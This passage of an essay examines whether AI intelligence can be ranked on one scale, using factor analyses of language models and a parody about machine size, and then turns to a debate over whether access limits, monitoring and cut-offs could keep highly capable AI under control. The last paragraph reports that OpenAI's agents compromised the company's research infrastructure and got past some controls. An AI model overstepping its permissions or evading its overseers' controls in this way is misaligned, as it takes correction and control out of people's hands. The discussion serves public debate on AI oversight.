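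Suppose an AI scores 10 at hacking and 3 at persuasion, while a human scores 4 and 6. If both skills count equally, the AI has the higher average, 6.5 to 5. If persuasion counts four times as much as hacking, the human has the higher weighted average, 5.6 to 4.4.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI systems combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. An image classifier may recognise objects under a huge range of conditions and then confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. This mistake doesn't prove that the classifier is stupid, any more than optical illusions prove that people are. Likewise, a high IQ score doesn't show that an AI has the other abilities that tend to go with high scores in humans.

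This argument also affects the idea of an intelligence explosion. To say that intelligence is growing exponentially, we need a scale for it. Without one, we can still say that a model's hacking success or the length of the tasks it completes is growing exponentially, which is more useful to know.

Some evidence supports a single scale, at least among language models. Psychologists have found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and that one common factor typically explains 40–60% of the variation in scores. Krakauer analysed 19 AI models in the same way and found that one factor explained 90% of the variation across five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. Part of this is because newer models do better at everything, but the factor still explained 77% after Krakauer removed the trend over time.

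The factor may be getting weaker. It explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 77% among those from the following six months, although each group contained only seven models. Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation and the use of tools. Krakauer also found that, after removing the common factor, what remains of the scores on different tests is mostly negatively correlated. This is weak evidence for the trade-off between skills that Krakauer infers from it. When five tests contribute about equally to a common factor, removing it forces the remainders to add up to roughly zero, so their average correlation will be about −0.25 whatever the models are like, and Krakauer's average was −0.24.

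Even if one number captured every difference between language models, we still wouldn't know how to compare a model with a person. Taller people tend to be heavier, so it makes sense to call one person bigger than another, but that doesn't help much in comparing a person with a python, which can be longer but lighter.

### Machines larger than people

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel et al., 2017) parodies arguments like these by applying them to size, offering seven proofs that no machine could be larger than a human. One is that "human-level largeness" has no clear meaning. Another is that a human and a machine together will always be larger than the machine alone.

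The AI Futures Project uses the parody in its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. It is hard to say whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is. Similarly, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but he was more intelligent than a tree shrew. If the world had contained only tree shrews and Mozart was going to arrive in a few years, the most useful warning would have been that something more intelligent was coming.

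This works because the jet is longer, taller, heavier and wider than a person, so it comes out ahead however we weigh those measures. Similarly, we could sensibly call an AI more intelligent than humans if it beat us at everything that mattered, without deciding whether hacking counts for more than persuasion. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that AI systems will ever be ahead on everything, because they are built so differently from us. But an AI that can win by hacking alone could be dangerous well before then, even if it is much worse than people at physical tasks like folding laundry.

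The comparison with size is also awkward for anyone worried about takeover, because people can control things much larger than themselves, as a pilot does when flying a jumbo jet. The parody doesn't settle whether people could also control something much more intelligent than themselves, which we still need to know.

The joke about a human and a machine together is aimed at a claim that Narayanan and Kapoor also make, that there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI. The claim would be silly if it were about size, since a person standing on a train adds almost nothing to it. It is more serious as a claim about who would win a contest, because a person who can drive the train can use all its strength. But it assumes that the AI is helping, and people might not be able to trust the most capable systems.

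### Which disagreements are about words

One way to test whether a dispute is about a word is to restate it without that word. For example, Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, say that human intelligence isn't general. By their standard, even Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, is bad at chess, since a computer can easily beat him. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replies that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. The two sides don't seem to disagree about what people can learn in a lifetime, so they would have little left to argue about if they stopped using the word "general".

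Whether AGI has arrived, whether GPT-6.2 Astra's real score is 70.3% or 100%, and whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind also depend largely on how the terms are defined. The AI Futures Project isn't sure how much its disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor over "superintelligence" matters, since both sides agree that dangerously capable AI is worth discussing.

Other disagreements are factual and would remain even if everyone agreed on what "intelligence" means. People have different expectations about how much better AI will get at forecasting and persuasion, and they can describe these without mentioning intelligence. Marcus questions whether skill at unfamiliar games carries over to messy real-world tasks. People also disagree about whether humans would still be able to use their AI tools in a conflict.

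The largest factual dispute is whether people can stop capable AI systems from becoming powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor think they can. They recommend giving each system only the access its task requires, monitoring what it does, making its actions reversible and installing automatic cut-offs, like the circuit breakers that halt trading when a stock market crashes. They say people who worry about superintelligence have given up too early on limiting the power of AI systems, and rely instead on giving them the right goals.

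The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are useful while AI is close to human level, partly because they give people more time, but doubts that they would work against AI that is much more capable. It compares this to computer security, where good passwords and spam filters stop ordinary criminals, who won't spend a fortune on one victim, but not Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Organisations that face enemies like that also have to make sure their own staff are loyal, which is the equivalent of alignment.

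The answer to this question depends on how well particular controls restrain particular systems, which people can test, so changing the definition of intelligence can't settle it. When OpenAI's agents compromised the company's research infrastructure, they got past some of the controls, but the company could still tighten its restrictions. Both sides could cite that incident, but they would at least be arguing about the same events.
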